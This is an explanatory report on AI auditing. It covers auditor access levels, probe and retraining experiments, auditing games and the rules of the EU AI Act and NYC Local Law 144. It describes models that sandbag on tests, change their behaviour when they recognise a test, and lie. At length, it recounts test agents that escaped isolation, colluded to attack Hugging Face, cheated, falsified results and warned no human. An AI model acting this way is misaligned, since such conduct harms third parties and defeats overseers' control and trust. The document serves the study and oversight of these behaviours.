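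Activations let an auditor look for information that the model uses but doesn't express. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict something from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter conservative and liberal users in different ways. If no probe could tell from the activations which kind of user was writing, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. But an auditor can try only some probes, and a probe may fail only because it is too weak. An auditor who can also change activations can run experiments. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to recognising tests in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

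Retraining shows whether a model lacks an ability or has only learned not to use it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few examples can undo much of this. An auditor should therefore ask for retraining to test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Retraining matters most if customers will be able to retrain the model themselves or download its weights.

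If auditors can run the model on their own machines, the provider can't see their questions, alter the answers or limit the number of queries. A second auditor can also repeat the test on the same model file. The equipment is expensive, though. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. Auditors still have to check that the public gets the same model.

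### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of access with that of two other resources, queries and computing capacity. Their simulated auditor is a probe that learns from examples with known answers. It starts with only the model's final output and gains access step by step to earlier hidden layers (the successive stages of the calculation), back to the first. The probe's number of parameters represents the auditor's computing capacity. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of the three resources 64 times, with different data and starting points.

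| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Auditor's question | How large is the gap between two groups? | Did this answer come from this input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
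| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing capacity | Access, including the layer nearest the input | Access to one hidden layer |

For fairness gaps, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The larger savings from logits described earlier came from audits that tested a proxy for this gap.

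The other two tasks use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest replies score 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

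In the altered-answers task, the provider sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might report an approval that the model gave to a similar applicant with a slightly higher income. The final decision alone gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. The auditor can't detect the swap from the decision because "approve" is a plausible answer for either applicant. On average, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is nearest the input, so it probably retains details of the application, such as income, that later layers discard.

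These gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, which would be too low to catch a careful lender. Suppose the scores of honest and altered answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of honest answers trigger an alarm. At an AUROC of 0.69, the detector would then catch about 17% of altered answers. In the earlier example, where changing two of 400 answers was enough to pass, it would flag about 20 honest answers and miss both altered ones about two-thirds of the time. The average includes probes with very little data, so an auditor with more data would do better. An auditor with the weights wouldn't need a detector, because they could run the model on the application and check whether the answer matched.

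For lies, Goyal and colleagues used existing records in which language models judged whether statements were true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions.

Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average AUROC was 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. Full access to the hidden layers added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

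The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, such as denying knowledge of a subject when a user stated a harmful purpose. With all the layers and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on new ones. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies and the auditor again accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, then under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 95 of the lies, and one with 0.67 catches about 15. Both also flag 495 honest replies.

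When the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts of familiar lies usually lowered its score on new ones. For one kind of lie, access to more layers also lowered the score. The probes may have partly learned to detect the traces that an instruction to deceive leaves in the activations, rather than lying in general. An auditor using such a detector should test it on several kinds of lie absent from its training data and report the worst result.

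The exact figures from these simulations won't apply to other audits. The classifiers have five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each, and the main comparisons use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which favours lucky runs. The order of importance is more believable, because there is a good reason for it in each task. "Full access" in this study means seeing every hidden layer. It doesn't include gradients, retraining or possession of the weights, and the simulated auditor can't choose a query in response to earlier answers.

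### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask a team to find it without telling them what it is. The best-known result in favour of deeper access is the hidden-objective game mentioned earlier, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team limited to queries failed. Because the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed, or whether either would have been enough alone.

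Auditors did worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three were harmless, although some had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team of three or four people received the weights of all five models and had to identify the two that underperformed.

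In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models on up to 16 correct solutions per test. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | Underperformed? | Auditors' estimate without retraining | Auditors' estimate with retraining |
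|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. They had relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, which made the harmless models' odd habits look suspicious. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough, and the odd habits set off false alarms in the probes too.

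Retraining on a single correct example sharply raised Cedar's scores, exposing that it had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that retraining on one correct example from the relevant test restored both models' full performance. But some harmless models also improved, so a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

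An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting how well the model performs after retraining, which they can measure, instead of claiming that it was underperforming deliberately, which is hard to establish. For a dangerous ability, performance after retraining is often what matters. The evidence is still thin, because Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one team of auditors. They also warn that their models may respond to retraining more readily than a model that developed the behaviour by itself.

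A larger experiment found that tools for reading activations often helped less than better questions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model under test and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

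With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made little difference to success or reduced it on other models. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

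Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or not work out what the evidence meant. A more capable agent or a human expert might get more from the same access. The three best tools are black-box, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. The auditor must be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, or send text without the usual division into user and assistant. Most auditors should ask for this access before asking for activations, since it reveals far less about how the model works.

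### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues make the general case for deeper access. Queries can show that a failure exists, but auditors can't run enough of them to cover a large model's possible inputs, and they tend to test the inputs they already suspect. Looking inside the model gives auditors other ways to find failures and a better chance of explaining them. Explanations matter because training a model on the failures an auditor found may not remove their cause.

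Apollo Research argues that auditors should assume models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results of black-box tests. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to retrain it, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also argues that if a company's own staff can suppress test recognition, outside evaluators should be able to as well. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from these rules.

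A model's recognition that it is being evaluated doesn't always affect its behaviour. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiments, telling agents that they were under evaluation made no significant difference. Giving outside evaluators the same access as the company is easier to defend. If a company needed activations to support a safety claim, an outsider who sees only the model's replies can't check how the company reached that claim.

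One reason to prefer queries, as Cen and Alur point out, is that black-box tests don't depend on how a model works inside, so an auditor can use the same test on very different models. Google went further while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for measuring a fairness gap, but not for explaining why a model refused someone.

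Providers' main worry is theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product without paying to train it, and can run it without the safeguards the provider places around it. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Their study had Google's support, and some of the threats it lists, unlike the LLaMA leak, are hypothetical, as they acknowledge.

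Limited access also carries some risk. If one layer of a model multiplies a list of n values, a, by a table of weights, W, the result is

y = Wa

An auditor who sees both a and y for n suitably different inputs can solve for every number in W. Casper and colleagues write that such values may allow someone to reconstruct a model's parameters, but that a small share of the weights would probably pose little risk. A competitor who can only query the model can still train an imitation on its answers, so refusing access to activations reduces the risk of copying but doesn't remove it.

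An auditor who reads the training code may also learn trade secrets that would help a competitor, even without copying a file. Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, and AI auditors could do the same.

One way to protect the weights is to have auditors examine the model on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, in which more than 300 experts from about 80 countries visit sites. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that auditors who work inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

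In November 2026 OpenAI began on-site assessments with four outside organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in analysing models' internals. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

This arrangement can make it harder for readers to check the findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers must still trust the auditor about any evidence they can't see. An auditor who accepts such terms should settle beforehand which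 evidence the report must contain to support its main claim.

Technical controls are another way to protect the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, which they can inspect completely, and then submit the tests for the provider to run on the real one. The trusted hardware described earlier could run the tests in a sealed part of a processor and sign the results so that the provider couldn't alter the results. Someone would still have to check what leaves the sealed part, because a test that returned enough internal values could reveal the weights. These checks would also slow down an auditor who wanted to follow up on a surprising result.

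Such arrangements take staff time and computing power on both sides, and more if a large model has to be retrained. Goyal and colleagues suggest treating resources such as queries and access to a model's internals as partly interchangeable. For example, a lender that refuses to reveal its model's hidden layers could offer 10,000 more queries instead. An auditor measuring a fairness gap should accept, since the queries will probably be more useful than the hidden layers. The offer should be refused if the auditor is looking for altered answers, because in the simulation no number of final decisions made up for the missing internal values.

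### Why the weights don't prove safe behaviour

The weights and the program that runs them describe a model's calculation completely. For a simple model, reading them can be enough to prove a claim about its behaviour. For example, the single-threshold loan model approves every applicant with an income of at least £30,000 and refuses everyone else, so sex never affects the decision. A large neural network combines billions of numbers, and no one can read its behaviour from them in this way.

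Software can try to prove a limit on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a model calculates an applicant's income rank, r, in two different places, where r lies between 0 and 1. It then subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.5:

score = r − r + 0.5

The score is always 0.5, so if the lender approves every score above zero, it approves everyone. A simple checking program might record only the range of each value, which would show that both copies lie between 0 and 1 but not that they are equal. It would then calculate that the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and couldn't rule out a refusal.

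The program can solve this by dividing the range of r into ten parts. Within each part, the two copies can differ by at most 0.1, so the score must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which proves the claim. But for a model with 50 inputs, each divided into ten parts, the program would have to check 10⁵⁰ combinations. Better programs track how values depend on one another and need fewer divisions, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

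A proof also needs an exact definition of failure. An auditor can write "the model never refuses an applicant who meets the published criteria" as a formula, because the criteria are rules about income and debts. Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful depends on a reader's judgement and sometimes on what the user does next, so nobody has a formula for it. The auditor could prove something about a second model's score for the reply, but the score may be wrong.

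Researchers who study how models work internally hope to provide strong evidence without a complete proof. If they understood the calculation behind a behaviour, they could predict that behaviour on many untested inputs. Casper and colleagues cite thorough studies of how networks perform simple tasks, but describe extending them to larger systems as an open problem. The UK game shows that a team with the weights but limited time can still be far from that understanding.

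Even a complete proof would cover only the model the auditor examined. A provider can connect that model to new tools, change the instructions it receives, or let customers retrain it.

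## What access auditors get in law and in practice

A law, a contract or the provider's goodwill usually sets the terms of an auditor's access, and those terms limit which claims the auditor can check. An auditor can meet the requirements of New York City's law on hiring tools without running the tool. The EU's AI Act lets officials start with documents, move to tests and, if those are not enough, examine source code or trained parameters. Beyond what such laws require, the developers of large language models mostly decide what outside evaluators see.

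### Bias audits in New York

A bias audit under Local Law 144 rests on two numbers for each group of candidates. The selection rate is the share of the group that the tool puts forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must at least calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio, according to the rule text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. In the city's example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 47% divided by 48%, or 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculations for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of ethnicity and sex.

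These figures usually come from records of past decisions, so they support a claim about an average. If the recorded candidates are a fair sample of later ones, the 1-point gap in the city's example has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. The law doesn't require auditors to calculate this margin, and it doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can meet the audit requirement by publishing a ratio of 0.5, though it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

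Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. For example, a tool might require five years' experience from women and three from men. If the women in the records have more experience, the tool may still select both groups at the same rate, giving an impact ratio of 1. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the name "disparate impact audit" because these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. They would not detect that a tool rejects nearly everyone over 50.

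An employer may also rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used such a tool, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools*. Pooling the data can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose two employers each have 500 male and 500 female candidates. At the first, the tool selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and at the second the rates are reversed. The pooled rates are 50% for both sexes, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but the ratio at each employer is 0.67. The auditor may also exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be 99 people in a set of 5,000 candidates.

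An employer without enough historical data can use test data instead, if the published summary explains why it did so and how it obtained the data. Someone then has to run the tool on new inputs, and the auditor could include matched pairs of candidates who differ only in sex. This comparison is optional, because the rules require only the same rates and ratios.

Few of these audits are public. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all they could find up to early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

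In an audit, the New York State Comptroller examined how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that in a review of 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

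The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. When an employer posts no audit, the public can't tell from its website whether it has no such tool or is hiding one. Better enforcement of the duty to publish would show only that audits exist. The department would need the underlying records to check the audits' figures.

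### Documents, tests and source code under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. If the lender served customers in the EU, its model would have to meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

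Before launch, the lender would assess its own compliance, with no outside auditor. Outside assessment applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider of such a system must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to certify products, unless it has fully applied the relevant EU standards. Annex VII of the Act describes how the notified body works:

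1. It examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires, gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
2. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. If every other reasonable means of checking compliance has proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

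With access to the data, the notified body can determine whether the test items were also in the training data, which outsiders can usually only guess. By running its own tests, it can search for failures and submit matched pairs. With access to the parameters, it could also examine how the model reaches a decision, although it would face the same difficulties as auditors given full access in experiments.

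After launch, oversight passes to a national market surveillance authority, which is normally the financial regulator for a lender. Under Article 74, the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and data sets that its task requires. The authority gets the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

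An authority that reads the source code will find the rule that women need £32,000 and men £30,000 only if a programmer wrote it there. If the model learned the rule from past decisions, the rule will be somewhere in the weights, and the code will show only how the training worked. Annex VII expressly mentions parameters, but Article 74 mentions only source code, so an authority that needs the weights may have to argue for access to them under its other powers.

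General EU product law lets the authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do so remotely. For an AI service sold online, an official could presumably use an ordinary customer's account to check whether the provider treated the official test differently.

Allowing access to source code or parameters only as a last resort protects trade secrets, and it is sensible for a claim about approval rates, which tests can settle. It wastes time when tests cannot settle the claim. The Act provides for cases where other means are "insufficient", so an authority shouldn't have to run thousands of pointless queries first. The authority can instead explain in its request why two models with the same outputs could differ on the point at issue.

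Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can do so to check a provider's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It may ask for access through a programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

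Article 92 lets the Commission ask for source code without first exhausting queries. But it doesn't say whether the "further" means of access it allows include activations, retraining or a copy of the weights, which matter far more than source code for finding hidden abilities. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that refuses access has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

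| Regime | Usual evidence | Deeper access | Claims the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Past decisions, or results on test data | None | Averages over the recorded candidates |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Documents, data sets and, if needed, the assessor's own tests | Trained model and parameters, as a last resort | Averages, failures and the effect of changing one feature; with the parameters, some claims about the mechanism |
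| AI Act, Article 74 | Documents, data sets and tests | Source code, as a last resort | Averages, failures and the effect of changing one feature; with the code, how the provider built the system |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Information from the provider, then queries | Source code and other technical means | What a general-purpose model can do, and how often it fails on inputs the evaluators sample |

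### Access levels for voluntary evaluations

Most outside evaluations of large language models take place before any authority asks for one. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests what appropriate access could mean. Its levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model with information about it and time to work. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels.

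AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer has. The evaluator can read the model's raw reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and query a version without safety training. If that version also fails to help with a dangerous request, the evaluator can rule out that the model has merely learned to refuse. AL2 adds output probabilities and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds activations, gradients and full reports of the company's internal tests.

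Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. The Code is more specific about time, listing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's on-site assessments, which began in November, may change that.

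*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's findings. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as the model.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months querying the model and takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical finding is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding depends heavily on how well the auditors searched. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit can miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, as well as anything the company conceals.

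At AAL-2, the auditor works for months with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check that customers get the audited model and can report whether the company followed its release procedure. Deliberate fraud could still escape notice. AAL-3 adds white-box access to all the company's models and years of continuous monitoring. AAL-4 uses several independent teams and unannounced inspections, and is meant to withstand active deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies, and say that nobody can yet carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which conduct such assessments and would get more work if companies took the advice.

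The levels on the two scales don't correspond. AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, so a reader can't tell from "level 1" alone what the auditor saw.

Companies describe their own practice more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It divides outside assessments by purpose:

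- Confirmation checks the company's own work, by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- Robustness work applies the assessor's own methods, including attempts to get round the safeguards.
- Supplementation adds expertise that the company lacks, such as a biologist's help in designing a test.

Only the first two test a company's claims. Confirmation can also mean reading documents without touching the model, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a system may not work in practice the way its documents say it was meant to. An assessor who has only read the documents can judge whether the company's argument follows from its results, but not whether those results are right. When assessors rerun tests, they usually choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a limit, so the error rate they find doesn't apply to the company's tests as a whole.

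### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

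Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of computing for the analysis. The two sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

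The investigators first had about 80 transcripts, then about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied the transcripts of every agent that a simple search linked to the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

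When the investigators repeated the check on 100 messages, they could trace 99 to an agent in the new set. At 95% confidence, this means agents missing from the set sent less than about 5% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An auditor can use the same method whenever a provider selects the records, as long as there is a second set of records to sample from. For instance, a lender's auditor could draw names from the complaints file and check whether those people's applications are in the archive.

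About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could read its raw reasoning, which customers seldom see, but couldn't send it prompts. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran the other 5%, but its behaviour would have been weak evidence about the unreleased model.

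The records were enough for questions about what had happened. Questions about what would happen under other conditions needed new runs.

| Question | What the records supported | What would have needed new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents work together to attack Hugging Face? | Yes; their messages and actions show it | Nothing |
| Did they know that the attack was outside their task? | Many wrote that it was, and very few held back | Whether a plainer instruction would have stopped them |
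| Did any of them warn a human? | A search found three to six that considered it and none that did | Whether they would have used an easy way to report |
| Did the test contribute? | Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and looked for ways to cheat | How often the same model cheats when every task can be solved |
| How much did working together help? | The group reached goals that METR thinks one agent probably couldn't have | How far single agents get on the same goals |
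| Would safety filters have prevented the attack? | The filters were off for the test; METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions | The same test with the filters on |

METR also lists three topics that the investigation didn't cover: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Records of other tests could help with the first. Studying the second would require running the model, and studying the third would require the training records and probably retraining experiments.

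Even the findings about past events are less certain than they might seem from the number of transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it classed 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as wanting information about how the test was scored. The investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, given that other copies of it had taken part in the attack. Using a different model to read the transcripts, or having people check a random sample of the classifications, would have reduced this doubt.

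The agents had also falsified actions or results in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications investigators found were small and obvious trials, but careful ones would be harder to spot. This weakens a finding that something didn't happen more than a finding that it did.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR marks the paraphrases and notes where OpenAI removed details. It says OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting judgements, but it stands by its conclusions.

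In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The criticism is fair for the dates and the missing model. It is weaker for the transcripts, because the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller one, although it was free to refuse.

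It isn't clear that the AI Act would have given an official more access. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said it never intended to release this model. The Commission could more easily have used Article 92 to examine GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader needs to know these limits to judge a finding. In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish an audit card, a short standard statement that accompanies the results. It covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. An auditor of the lender's model might fill in the technical part like this:

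| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Decisions only, through a test account, from 3 to 28 May 2027. The auditor asked for scores and the lender refused. |
| Version | The model file with the published hash. The lender states that customers get the same file; the auditor didn't check. |
| Inputs | 3,000 applications drawn at random from the first quarter of 2027, and 1,000 matched pairs. A further 400 queries searched for failures and don't count towards any rate. |
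| Settings | The lender's usual approval threshold, with its hand-written rules switched on. One run for each input. |
| Redactions | The lender removed the value of the threshold. This doesn't affect the results. |
| Untested claims | Accuracy, since nobody yet knows who will repay. Applicants paid in foreign currency. The reasons for any refusal. |

The card should list refused requests, because they show whether the auditor was denied evidence or chose not to seek it. For redactions, the auditor should say who asked for them, what kind of information they removed and whether any conclusion depends on it. If the provider won't allow that disclosure, the auditor should leave out any conclusion that depends on the redacted information, since nobody else could assess it.

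The entry for the version should also specify when the finding lapses. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. The lender's card could include a note that the results no longer apply once the hash or the approval threshold changes.

The list of untested claims is the part of an audit report that a provider has the least reason to want, and readers can't reconstruct it from the results. Its entries should be specific. "Further research is needed" would be true of any audit, but a lender with a new branch near the border that reads "the auditor did not test applicants paid in foreign currency" will know it needs another audit.
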